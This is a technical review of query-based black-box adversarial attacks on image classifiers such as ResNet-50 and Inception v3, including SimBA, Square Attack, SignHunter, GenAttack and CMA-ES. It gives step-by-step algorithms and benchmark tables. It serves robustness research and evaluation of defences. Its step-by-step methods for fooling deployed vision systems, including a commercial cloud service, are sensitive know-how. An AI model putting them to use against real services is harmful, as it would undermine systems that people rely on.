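Guo and colleagues used α = 0.2, so the perturbation has a length of at most 2 after 100 steps and needs at least 625 steps to reach 5, the usual l2 limit on ImageNet. Halving α allows four times as many steps for the same maximum length.

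They ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against ResNet-50:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 85.4% | 28,174 | 8.27 |
| Bandits | 80.5% | 5,251 | 5.00 |
| SimBA, pixels | 98.6% | 1,665 | 3.98 |
| SimBA, cosines | 97.8% | 1,283 | 3.06 |

NES is at a disadvantage here because it was built for an l-infinity limit. A few hard images also raise the average query counts, while the median attack took only 944 queries with pixels and 582 with cosines. Searching only low frequencies is faster on most images but excludes some solutions. In targeted attacks, the cosine version had a lower median (4,854 queries against 7,038) but failed on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on every image.

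SimBA also worked on Google's Cloud Vision service. The attacker tried to remove the top three labels from the service's output, using the highest score among those three as the loss. Within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 at the time, the attack succeeded on about 70% of 50 images, compared with 25% for a label-only attack.

SimBA uses each direction only once, and later directions are perpendicular to it, so later steps cannot undo an early one that turns out to be poor. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that under a fixed l2 limit of 5, SimBA's success rate stops rising once the perturbation reaches that limit.

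### Why the corners are enough

Under an l-infinity limit of ε, the permitted images fill a box around the original. Many attacks search only the corners of this box, where every pixel value has changed by exactly +ε or −ε.

Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, justify this with a linear approximation. For small changes,

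L(x′) ≈ L(x) + Σ g_i · (x′_i − x_i)

where g_i is the i-th entry of the gradient. Each value contributes its own term to the sum, and that term is smallest when the value moves as far as it can against the sign of g_i. If the gradient is (2, −1) and ε is 0.05, the best change is (−0.05, +0.05), which lowers the loss by 0.15. Any smaller movement of either value lowers it less.

A neural network's loss is not linear, so the best image need not lie at a corner. Moon and colleagues checked this with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, which repeatedly steps along the gradient and clips the result to the limit. PGD can stop anywhere in the box, but when they ran it to convergence on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 images, most values in the perturbation ended at +ε or −ε. The results on ImageNet were similar.

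The attacker now only has to find a sign for each value. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 values, so there are still 2^268,203 possible combinations of signs, and the attacker has to change many signs at once.

### Parsimonious: blocks that split

Moon and colleagues' attack, usually called Parsimonious, gives the perturbation the same sign across each block of pixels. It works on a perturbation of 256 × 256 pixels, which it enlarges to the size of the image. The first blocks are 32 pixels wide, so there are 8 × 8 blocks in each of the three colour channels, or 192 signs to choose. Every block starts at −ε.

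The attacker takes 64 blocks at a time, measures how much switching each one alone to +ε would lower the loss, and ranks them by the result. The attacker then measures the top block again, since earlier switches may have changed its effect. If it still ranks first and still lowers the loss, the attacker switches it. If it has dropped behind another block, it goes back into the ranking with its new value. A second pass checks whether any switched blocks should return to −ε. The attacker then splits every block into four and repeats the process with blocks 16 pixels wide, then 8, and so on.

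Measuring only the top block saves many queries, because a plain greedy search remeasures every remaining block after each switch. The shortcut is safe if a block's benefit can only shrink as other blocks switch, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues show that classifiers can violate it. In their two-value example, switching the second value raises the attacker's objective by 0.57 before the first value switches and by 1.43 afterward. The shortcut is therefore a heuristic, though in their tests on CIFAR-10 a greedy search over signs did about as well as PGD with full gradient access.

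On 10,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, the Parsimonious attack fooled Inception v3 98.5% of the time and took 722 queries on average. Bandits reached 94.9% with 1,030 queries, and NES reached 80.3% with 1,660. On the images where NES succeeded, Parsimonious needed 376 queries and Bandits 603. Parsimonious also led at ε = 0.01, with a success rate of 81.3%, compared with 72.4% for Bandits and 48.2% for NES. The only setting to choose is the initial block size, and the success rate stayed high with blocks of 32, 64 or 128 pixels.

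### SignHunter: flip half, then a quarter

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) presents SignHunter, an attack that searches for the signs by repeated halving. It starts with an arbitrary sign for every value, for example all plus. The attacker flips all the signs and keeps the flip if the loss gets no worse, then does the same with the first half of the values, the second half, each quarter, each eighth, and so on.

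Suppose an image has four values and a gradient of (3, 1, −2, −1). The change in the loss, as a multiple of ε, is then:

| Query | Signs | Change in loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | + + + + | +1 | – |
| Flip all | − − − − | −1 | keep |
| Flip the first half | + + − − | +7 | undo |
| Flip the second half | − − + + | −7 | keep |

The attacker has found the best corner after four queries, whereas flipping the signs one at a time would take five. The gap grows if large parts of the image share a sign. With 268,203 values and one correct sign for each half, SignHunter would still need four queries, while flipping the signs one at a time would take 268,204.

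Real gradients are less orderly. Running SignHunter down to single values takes roughly two queries per value, or about 536,000 for Inception v3. If the loss were linear, the result would be at least as good as a one-step white-box attack that uses the true signs. With a budget of 10,000 queries, SignHunter can finish testing 4,096 chunks of about 65 values each and start the next round. Most attacks succeed much earlier, because SignHunter perturbs every image it queries by the full ε, and any of these images may fool the classifier.

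SignHunter splits the flattened list of values into chunks, whereas Parsimonious splits square blocks. If the list runs through the image row by row, the chunks are horizontal strips. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly say the attack does not use the similarity between neighbouring pixels, and suggest grouping the values according to the image as a future improvement.

SignHunter does not suit l2 limits because it changes every value in the image by the same amount. On Inception v3, an l2 length of 5 allows each value to change by just 2.5 levels out of 255. Other attacks can concentrate the change where it has the most effect. On ImageNet, Bandits needed fewer queries than SignHunter under the l2 limit for any success rate above about 35%.

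### Square Attack, step by step

The l-infinity version of Square Attack combines random search, perturbations at the corners of the l-infinity ball, and blocks of equal sign, but the blocks can lie anywhere in the image.

1. Divide the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random and add it to the original image. Clip the values to between 0 and 1, and query the result.
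2. Look up the current side length h in a fixed schedule.
3. Choose a random position for a square of h by h pixels, with every position inside the image equally likely.
4. For each of the three colour channels, choose +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every pixel in the square.
5. Project the image back into the permitted region, by clipping each value to within ε of the original and then to between 0 and 1.
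6. Query the new image. If the margin loss is lower than the best so far, keep the square. Otherwise discard it.
7. Stop if the margin loss is negative or the queries have run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Adding 2ε in step 4 moves a value to the upper limit of the box, whichever side it starts on. If the original value is 0.50 and ε is 0.05, the current value is either 0.45 or 0.55. Adding 0.10 to 0.45 gives 0.55, and adding it to 0.55 gives 0.65, which the projection cuts back to 0.55. Each of the three channels goes fully up or fully down, so the attacker is in effect painting the square one of eight colours. A later square can paint over an earlier one, so Square Attack, unlike SimBA, can undo a bad change.

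The side length comes from p, the share of the image that one square covers. For an image w pixels wide, h is the whole number closest to √(p · w²). With 10,000 iterations, p halves after iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Andriushchenko and colleagues start with p = 0.05 for l-infinity attacks on ImageNet, which gives the following schedule for an image 224 pixels wide:

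| After iteration | Share of the image p | Side h in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

Large squares change the loss most early in the attack, when the image is still easy to improve. Later, a large square would undo as much progress as it makes, but small ones can still refine the pattern. Half of the successful attacks on ResNet-50 finish within 11 queries, so the typical attack uses only the stripes and a few squares 50 pixels wide, and the lower half of the table matters only for hard images.

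For other budgets, the attacker scales the schedule. With 1,000 iterations, the first halving comes after iteration 1 and the last after iteration 800. An attack with a budget of 1,000 therefore behaves differently from the first 1,000 queries of an attack with a budget of 10,000.

The starting value of p is the only setting to choose, and it makes little difference. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried values from 0.0125 to 0.4 on ResNet-50, and the attack always succeeded, with an average below 140 queries for every value. The random seed matters even less. Over ten runs with different seeds, the average was 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2.

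### Why squares of a single colour

Andriushchenko and colleagues derive the shape from the way convolutional networks process an image. The first layer of such a network slides small filters over the image, each a grid of s by s weights. The response at each position is the weighted sum of the s × s pixel values under the filter. If the attacker changes some of those pixels by at most ε, the response changes by at most

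ε · (sum of |w_ij| over the changed pixels under the filter)

The bound is largest when the attacker has changed every pixel under the filter. An attacker who may change k pixels should therefore arrange them so that as many filter positions as possible lie completely inside the changed area. For 36 pixels and a filter 3 pixels wide:

| Shape | Filter positions completely inside |
|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
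| 4 × 9 | 2 × 7 = 14 |
| 3 × 12 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| 2 × 18 | 0 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the shape closest to one, is best for any number of pixels k ≥ s².

This argument doesn't explain why the whole square should have the same sign, because reaching the bound requires matching the sign of each pixel's change to the sign of the weight above it, which a square of one colour cannot do. The square has a single sign because gradients tend to be similar at neighbouring pixels, the same regularity that Bandits exploits with tiles. Suppose the gradient is constant over a square 50 pixels wide. In each colour channel, if every pixel changes with the same sign, the 2,500 equal contributions add up. If each pixel's sign is random and independent, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total is only √2,500 = 50 times a single contribution.

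There is also a convergence proof for a slightly different, slower version of the attack, in which every pixel in the square gets its own random sign. If the loss is smooth and pixel values are unbounded, this version eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. The proof does not carry over to squares with a single sign because, for example, if the gradient alternated between plus and minus like a chessboard, its contributions would cancel inside every square of even width.

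To see which choices matter, Andriushchenko and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time. They ran it on 1,000 ImageNet images against ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, and every version succeeded on every image:

| Shape of the change | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | one per pixel and channel | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
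| Square | one per pixel and channel | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Gathering the changed pixels into a square reduces the average number of queries from 401 to 153, and giving each channel a single sign reduces it further to 73. Each change helps much more when combined with the other. With scattered pixels, a single sign per channel only reduces the average from 401 to 339. The exact shape matters less, since rectangles of random proportions need just 27% more queries than squares.

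The stripes mainly speed up the easy attacks. Compared with random noise, they cut the median number of queries by more than half but the average by only a fifth. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because they had found convolutional networks especially sensitive to such patterns, but they do not explain why vertical stripes should work better than horizontal ones.

The filter argument applies most directly to ordinary convolutional networks, but the attack does not depend on them. It succeeded on every image against three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels, and took between 48 and 86 queries on average. It also works on vision transformers (see the tests of class drift below).

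### How Square Attack compares under an l-infinity limit

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the average and median number of queries over successful attacks:

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |
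| Parsimonious | 1.5%, 722, 237 | – | – |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |

Square Attack has the lowest failure rate and average query count on all three networks. SignHunter, the closest competitor in this table, needs 1.8 to 3 times as many queries. The median of 1 on VGG-16 means the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. The figures for Parsimonious come from its own paper, while Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the other attacks.

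Bandits does better here than in its original paper, where it failed on 8.4% of images against VGG-16. Andriushchenko and colleagues traced the difference to a bug in the published code. VGG-16 expects standardised pixel values, but the code skipped standardisation when it selected the images that the network classified correctly, so the original experiment attacked the wrong set of images.

Square Attack's lead is smaller in targeted attacks. On Inception v3, with a budget of 100,000 queries, it averaged 4,584 queries, compared with 7,184 for Parsimonious and 8,814 for SignHunter. Square Attack and Parsimonious succeeded on every image, and SignHunter failed on 1.1%.

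### The l2 version

An l2 limit applies to the perturbation as a whole, so once its l2 norm has reached ε, strengthening it in one place requires weakening it elsewhere. The l2 version of Square Attack therefore reduces the perturbation in one square window and increases it in another.

At each step, the attacker picks two windows at random, W1 and W2, sets the perturbation in W2 to zero and increases the perturbation's length in W1 to keep the total length the same. For example, if the perturbation in one colour channel has length 0.3 in W1 and 0.4 in W2, and the windows do not overlap, W1 ends up with length √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. If clipping the values to between 0 and 1 has shortened the perturbation earlier, the attacker also adds the unused length to W1.

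The attack replaces the content of W1 with a mixture of its previous content and a fixed pattern with a random sign. The pattern has two halves of opposite sign, each with a strong peak in the middle that fades towards the edges. In a window 8 pixels wide, the magnitudes range from 0.04 at the faintest edge to 1.46 at the peaks, before scaling. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this shape because successful l2 perturbations tend to be concentrated in a few places. The attack starts from a 5-by-5 grid of these patterns, with p initially set to 0.1.

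On ResNet-50 with an l2 limit of 5, this version failed on 0.7% of the images and took 616 queries on average. Giving every pixel in the pattern its own random sign raised the failure rate to 3.3% and the average to 1,050 queries. The choice of starting point made little difference, as the average ranged only from 616 to 696 queries across the four tested with this pattern. The l2 attack needs about eight times as many queries as the l-infinity attack, as one would expect from its tighter limit.

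### Class drift

SimBA lowers the probability of the correct class regardless of which other class gains. An ImageNet classifier has 999 wrong classes, and the freed probability may spread over many of them. Tariolle and Yger (2026) call this class drift in *Opportunistic Target Selection*. For example, one change might raise the probability of "fox" and the next that of "dog", so the attacker uses queries on classes that never overtake the correct one.

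Their remedy is to turn an untargeted attack into a targeted one partway through. The attacker runs the untargeted attack for a few iterations, finds the highest-scoring wrong class, and from then on raises only that class's probability. Switching after 5 iterations worked as well as switching after 500.

Tariolle and Yger tested this on 100 ImageNet images with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. They allowed 10,000 iterations for SimBA and Square Attack and 5,000 for Bandits. In the last column, the attacker knows from the start which class an ordinary untargeted run would eventually have reached. The success rates on ResNet-50 were:

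| Attack | Untargeted | With the switch | With the class known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 43% | 70% | 70% |
| Square Attack with cross-entropy loss | 81% | 94% | 95% |
| Bandits | 25% | 24% | 25% |

A SimBA iteration can take two queries, so SimBA's real budget was larger than that of Square Attack.

Targeted attacks are normally much harder than untargeted ones, but choosing a target helps here because the attacker picks the class that is already closest to becoming the top prediction. The usual targeted experiment assigns the class at random, and with a random target SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 dropped to 14%. The original photograph already provides most of the information needed to choose a good target. In a test with 15,000 iterations, SimBA succeeded on 79% of the images when it targeted the runner-up class from the start, and on 80% when it explored first.

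Square Attack normally uses the margin loss, which prevents this kind of drift by tracking the highest-scoring wrong class at every step. With that loss and 15,000 iterations, it succeeded on 98.7% of the images both with and without the switch. With cross-entropy, the switch raised the success rate from 85.0% to 98.0%, which is still slightly lower. The margin loss is therefore the better choice for Square Attack, and it makes the switch unnecessary.

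An attacker who sees all the probabilities can compute the margin loss, because the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two raw scores. This weakens Tariolle and Yger's argument that their method is still useful for attacks that work with probabilities, which assumes that the margin loss needs raw scores. SimBA should also be able to compute the margin this way.

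The improvement also varies a lot between networks. On the other four that Tariolle and Yger tested, SimBA gained between 1 and 6 percentage points, including a rise from 46% to 52% on the transformer ViT-B/16. Square Attack with cross-entropy already succeeded on every image against those four. The switch made no significant difference on two adversarially trained networks, which had been trained on attacked images to resist such attacks. On the larger of the two, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or never succeeded for about four-fifths of the images, so there were few cases where a better direction could help.

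### Learning the schedule

The halving points in Square Attack's schedule are hand-picked, and other researchers have made different choices. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences, includes a version of Square Attack that starts with squares covering 80% of the image.

In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) replaced the schedule with a small neural network. Their version is called Meta Square Attack, or MetaSquare. The network has two hidden layers of 10 neurons. It takes as input how far the attack has progressed and how often recent squares have lowered the loss, and outputs the side length of the next square. A second network of the same size sets the probabilities of the eight colours, based on how well each has done so far. Every colour's probability stays above zero, so the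 attack keeps trying all of them.

Yatsura and colleagues trained both networks on a single CIFAR-10 classifier to which they had full access. They used its gradient to adjust the two networks so that the next square would do as much damage as possible. After training, the attack needs only scores, like the original, and they used it unchanged on other classifiers and on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of all 1,000 images on which the attack had not succeeded, counting only images that the classifier got right at first. The original schedule comes first in each pair and the learned one second, with ε = 0.05:

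| Network and attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 8.8 / 2.9 | 5.1 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Inception v3, untargeted | 16.6 / 10.2 | 6.1 / 5.1 | 2.3 / 2.6 | 1.0 / 1.3 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 76.9 / 67.1 | 75.1 / 52.0 | 62.5 / 27.8 | 34.4 / 12.1 |

In untargeted attacks, the learned schedule helps most when queries are scarce. On Inception v3, it is slightly worse than the original with 2,500 queries or more. Across 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, it lowered accuracy under attack by 4.3 percentage points more than the better of the two hand-made schedules at 500 queries, but by only 0.4 points more at 5,000. In targeted attacks, where even 5,000 queries are few, the gains remain large throughout.

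Some of the learned schedule's gain on ImageNet comes from using larger squares than the original schedule does. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a limit of 4/255, the original schedule left 59.8% of images correctly classified after 500 queries. AutoAttack's hand-made schedule, which starts with a larger square, left 54.6%, and the learned schedule left 52.5%. AutoAttack's schedule thus achieved about 70% of the learned schedule's improvement.

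The learned size rule shrinks the squares over time, as in the original attack, but more slowly while many of them are still succeeding. The colour network contributes much less than the size rule. In one attack it chose black and white about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% if all eight colours were equally likely. On a defended CIFAR-10 classifier, adding it to the learned sizes changed the accuracy under attack by less than one percentage point at every query budget.

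### Changing few pixels by any amount

Random search also works under limits other than l-infinity and l2. Sparse-RS (Croce et al., 2022) uses it for attacks that may change only a few pixels but give them any colour. One version, Patch-RS, searches for a single connected patch. These changes are plainly visible but leave the rest of the picture intact.

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers small parts of the image with thin rectangles that look like scratches. For an untargeted attack, each rectangle is 24 pixels long and 1 or 2 pixels wide, with a random position, angle and colour. The attacker adds rectangles one at a time, trying 25 candidates for each and keeping the one that leaves the correct class with the lowest probability. Once the rectangles cover 1% or 2% of the image, the attacker stops adding them. Each later step removes one rectangle, tries 25 others in its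 place, and keeps a new one only if it improves on the old. Covering 2% of a 224-pixel image takes at least 21 rectangles, and therefore about 525 queries.

Gupta and colleagues ran three attacks on the same hardware, against ResNet-50 with 2% coverage and a budget of 10,000 queries. IMPACT, the third attack, uses evolutionary search to shape several irregular patches. The averages count each failure as 10,000 queries:

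| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE needs only slightly fewer queries than IMPACT but runs about 100 times faster. The comparison is not quite even, because individual images can exceed STROKE's 2% limit. The attack stops adding rectangles when the average coverage over the whole batch of images reaches 2%.

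The replacement phase helps most when coverage is low. With rectangles of 18 by 2 pixels, it raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% coverage, and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%. But the version without it used fewer queries, because it stopped as soon as it reached the coverage threshold. The shape of the marks made little difference. Against ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, rectangles succeeded on 97% to 99% of images, and circles and ellipses of about the same area succeeded on 95% to 98%.

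Targeted attacks remain hard under this limit. At 2% coverage and 10,000 queries, STROKE reached a success rate of 80.0% on VGG-16 and 70.8% on ViT-B/16, but 43.0% on ResNet-50. IMPACT's own paper reports 57.8% on ResNet-50.

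## Evolutionary attacks and attacks that learn where to sample

Square Attack keeps one current image and draws each change from a search distribution that follows a preset schedule. An attacker can instead keep several images and combine the best of them, or adjust the search distribution during the attack. Both ideas come from evolutionary computation, a family of optimisation methods loosely modelled on natural selection. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) places several image attacks in this family, including the One Pixel attack, which evolves the positions and colours of a few changed pixels.

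### GenAttack: a population of images

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm for targeted attacks under an l-infinity limit. The attacker keeps a population of N candidate images and replaces it in rounds called generations.

1. Make N copies of the original image, and add independent random noise between −ε and +ε to every value of each copy.
2. Query every member and compute its fitness, which is log p_t − log(sum of all other probabilities), where p_t is the probability of the chosen class t. Stop if the classifier predicts t for the fittest member.
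3. Copy the fittest member unchanged into the next generation. For each remaining place, draw two parents at random, favouring fitter members.
4. Cross the parents over, by taking each value of the child from one parent or the other at random.
5. Mutate the child, by adding noise between −αε and +αε to each value with probability ρ. Clip the result to the limit. When the new generation is full, go back to step 2.

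The paper's formula for step 4 can favor the less fit parent. It gives the first parent a share of F1/(F1 + F2), where F1 and F2 are the parents' fitness values. Fitness is negative until the chosen class reaches a probability of 50%, so with values of −2 and −6 the fitter parent would supply only a quarter of the child. An implementation can instead use the selection probabilities from step 3, which are always positive.

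Each member of the population requires one query per generation, so a larger population explores more per generation but also uses more queries. Alzantot and colleagues chose six members after a test on 20 images. The median ImageNet attack took 11,081 queries, or about 1,850 generations.

For ImageNet, they also made the mutations smaller whenever progress stalled:

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 · 0.9^k)

α = max(0.15, 0.4 · 0.9^k)

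The exponent k counts the times the fittest member has gone 100 generations without improving. At the start, about half the values mutate, by up to 0.4ε. When k reaches 5, about 30% mutate, by up to 0.24ε. The attacker also searches a 96-by-96 grid and enlarges the result smoothly, as in AutoZOOM. Together, the two changes cut the median number of queries on Inception v3 from 97,493 to 11,081.

The original comparison was with ZOO. Each cell gives the success rate and the median number of queries over successful targeted attacks:

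| Dataset and l-infinity limit | GenAttack | ZOO |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.3 | 100%, 996 | 98%, 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 96.5%, 804 | 93.3%, 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet, 0.05 | 100%, 11,081 | 18%, 2,611,456 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. ZOO was a weak baseline, and GenAttack's lead over other attacks from 2018 was much smaller. Alzantot and colleagues list 13,099 queries for AutoZOOM and 14,737 for NES, but the median Ilyas and colleagues reported for NES with full scores is almost the same as GenAttack's.

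### CMA-ES and tiles

A genetic algorithm generates new candidates from the images in its current population, without an explicit search distribution. In an evolution strategy, the attacker draws candidates from an explicit distribution, usually a normal one, and moves and reshapes it according to the results. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) tried several evolution strategies with the tiles used in Bandits.

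The simplest evolutionary attack uses the (1+1) evolution strategy, which is close to random search. The attacker keeps one centre m, tries m + σX for a random X, and moves there if the loss is no higher. The step size σ doubles after a success and shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/4) after a failure. Four failures cancel one success, so σ settles where about one trial in five succeeds.

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, also learns which numbers should change together. It stores this in a covariance matrix C.

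1. Draw a batch of candidates from a normal distribution with centre m and covariance σ²C, and query them all.
2. Rank them by loss, and move m to a weighted average of the best ones.
3. Update C so that the directions that led to good candidates become more likely:

   C ← (1 − c) · C + (c/b) · p pᵀ + c(1 − 1/b) · Σ w_i y_i y_iᵀ

4. Increase σ if the centre keeps moving the same way, and reduce it if successive moves cancel out.

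In step 3, y_i is the vector from the old centre to the i-th best candidate, divided by σ, and w_i is its weight. The vector p is a running record of the centre's recent movement, and b and c are constants. If the best candidates tend to brighten one tile and darken another, the matching entry of C becomes negative, and later draws pair the two changes more often. The method uses only the candidates' ranking, whereas NES weights each direction by the loss.

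CMA-ES is hard to use on images because the matrix C becomes so large. A 50-by-50 grid of tiles in three colours has 7,500 numbers, so C has about 56 million entries. If the search covered every value in an Inception v3 image, C would have 72 billion. Diagonal CMA-ES avoids this by storing only one width for each number and ignoring how the numbers vary together.

Meunier and colleagues kept the perturbation within the limit in two ways. In the continuous version, the attacker searches over unrestricted numbers τ and adds ε · tanh(τ) to the image, so no change exceeds ε. Good perturbations tend to lie at the corners of the permitted box, which correspond to infinite values of τ, so occasional very large steps help. The (1+1) strategy succeeded on 97.3% of images with Cauchy noise, which produces such steps, and on 92.8% with normal noise. In the discrete version, the attacker learns the probability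 that each tile's sign is plus and draws a fresh set of signs for every query, so every query is at a corner.

The main test used 10,000 ImageNet images, Inception v3, ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Averages and medians are over successful attacks:

| Method | Grid | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, continuous | 50 × 50 | 0.8% | 630 | 259 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, continuous | 50 × 50 | 1.3% | 623 | 191 |
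| Diagonal CMA-ES, discrete | 30 × 30 | 2.3% | 424 | 20 |
| (1+1) strategy, Cauchy noise | 50 × 50 | 2.7% | 510 | 63 |
| Differential evolution | 50 × 50 | 24.0% | 699 | 149 |
| Random draws, no learning | 50 × 50 | 61.8% | 527 | 5 |

The discrete version is much faster on easy images but fails almost three times as often as full CMA-ES. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the two averages are close, at about 640 queries for the discrete version and 710 for full CMA-ES.

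Tiled noise fooled Inception v3 on 38% of the images without any learning, and half of those attacks needed five queries or fewer (last row). An evolution strategy starts by sampling similar noise, so it needs very few queries for the easy images, which explains much of its speed.

The covariance matrix probably contributes little to these untargeted attacks. A few hundred queries are too few to determine its millions of entries, and the (1+1) strategy does nearly as well without one. The matrix seems to matter more in longer attacks. With a budget of 100,000 queries, full CMA-ES succeeded on all 1,000 targeted attacks and took 6,662 queries on average. Diagonal CMA-ES succeeded on 94.0% and the (1+1) strategy on 83.2%. Full CMA-ES also takes much longer to run.

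Andriushchenko and colleagues compare two of these results, 630 and 424 queries, with Square Attack's 197. Part of the gap comes from the loss, since both figures are for cross-entropy and Square Attack used the margin loss. When Meunier and colleagues ran their attacks with a margin computed from probabilities, the average for full CMA-ES fell to 491 queries, with 0.6% failures, and the (1+1) strategy averaged 347, with 1.2% failures. The best of these attacks still needs 1.8 times as many queries as Square Attack.

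### QuEry Attack: a genetic algorithm with squares

Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, put Square Attack's stripes and squares into a genetic algorithm. QuEry Attack is untargeted and minimises the margin loss plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation:

fitness = f_y(x′) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x′) + λ‖x′ − x‖₂, with λ = 1

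Lapid and colleagues added the penalty because most of their adversarial examples lay at the edge of the permitted region, and they wanted examples closer to the original. The penalty probably has little effect. If the initial stripes cover the whole image, every value in the perturbation starts at +ε or −ε. Crossover only copies these values, and mutation sets them to +ε or −ε again, so all the candidates are at nearly the same l2 distance from the original.

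The population has 70 members, each starting with its own random stripes. To choose a parent, the attacker picks 25 members at random and takes the fittest. Crossover flattens the two parents into lists and swaps the section between two random points. Mutation paints a random square, whose side shrinks on a schedule like Square Attack's. Each pair of parents produces one unmutated child and two mutated ones. The next population consists of the 69 children from 23 pairs and the fittest member of the old population.

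The tests used 200 images per dataset and up to 84,000 queries per ImageNet image. Each cell gives the success rate and the median number of queries:

| Network and limit | QuEry Attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, 12/255 | 100%, 22 | 95.5%, 32 |
| ResNet-50, 12/255 | 100%, 13 | 100%, 26 |
| VGG-16, 12/255 | 100%, 1 | 100%, 5 |
| Inception v3, 6/255 | 99.5%, 276 | 99.0%, 263 |
| ResNet-50, 6/255 | 100%, 211 | 99.0%, 248 |
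| VGG-16, 6/255 | 100%, 77 | 100%, 86 |

At 12/255, the median attack ends within the first 70 queries, before any crossover or mutation, so these rows mostly compare how the two attacks start. QuEry Attack tries up to 70 sets of stripes, while Square Attack tries one and then adds squares. Even at 6/255, the median attack lasts only about two to four generations.

The Square Attack figures also look weak. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported medians and success rates for the same three architectures that are about level with QuEry Attack's, though at the slightly looser limit of 12.75/255. Lapid and colleagues ran Square Attack from a general software library, and that implementation may explain the difference. They give no averages, so the table doesn't show how either attack performs on hard images.

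Evolution makes the attack easy to run in parallel because the members of a generation do not depend on each other. But an attacker who submits all 70 at once uses 70 queries, even if the first image would have succeeded.

### NAttack: learning a distribution

NES is also an evolution strategy, but Ilyas and colleagues used it to estimate the gradient at one image. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) instead searches for a distribution over permitted images whose average loss is low, so that a random draw from it is likely to be an adversarial example.

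The distribution is normal, with a mean μ that the attacker learns and a fixed standard deviation σ. For ImageNet, μ has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels. In each iteration, the attacker does the following.

1. Draw b random directions u_1, …, u_b and form z_i = μ + σu_i.
2. Enlarge each z_i to the size of the image, squeeze its values into the range 0 to 1 with a tanh function, and clip the result to the perturbation limit.
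3. Query these b images, and standardise the losses by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. Move the mean towards the directions with low losses:

   μ ← μ − (η/(bσ)) · Σ (standardised loss i) · u_i

If three images have losses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the standardised losses are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The mean then moves towards the first direction and away from the third. Subtracting the average loss serves the same purpose as the paired queries in NES.

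Another difference is that NAttack clips the image before each query, whereas NES clips it only after each step. Every loss in NAttack therefore comes from an image the attacker could use.

Li and colleagues measured each change's effect by adding the changes to NES one at a time. The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier that combined adversarial training with an encoding of the pixel values that hides the gradient. NES alone succeeded on 42.3% of the images. Clipping before the query raised this to 54.7%, adding the tanh transformation raised it to 83.3%, and standardising the losses raised it to 90.9%, almost the same as the full NAttack's 91.2%. The gap between NES and NAttack was smaller on ordinary classifiers. At a perturbation limit of 0.031, both attacks succeeded on every image against Inception v3, and on a CIFAR-10 network NAttack reached 100% and NES 96.8%.

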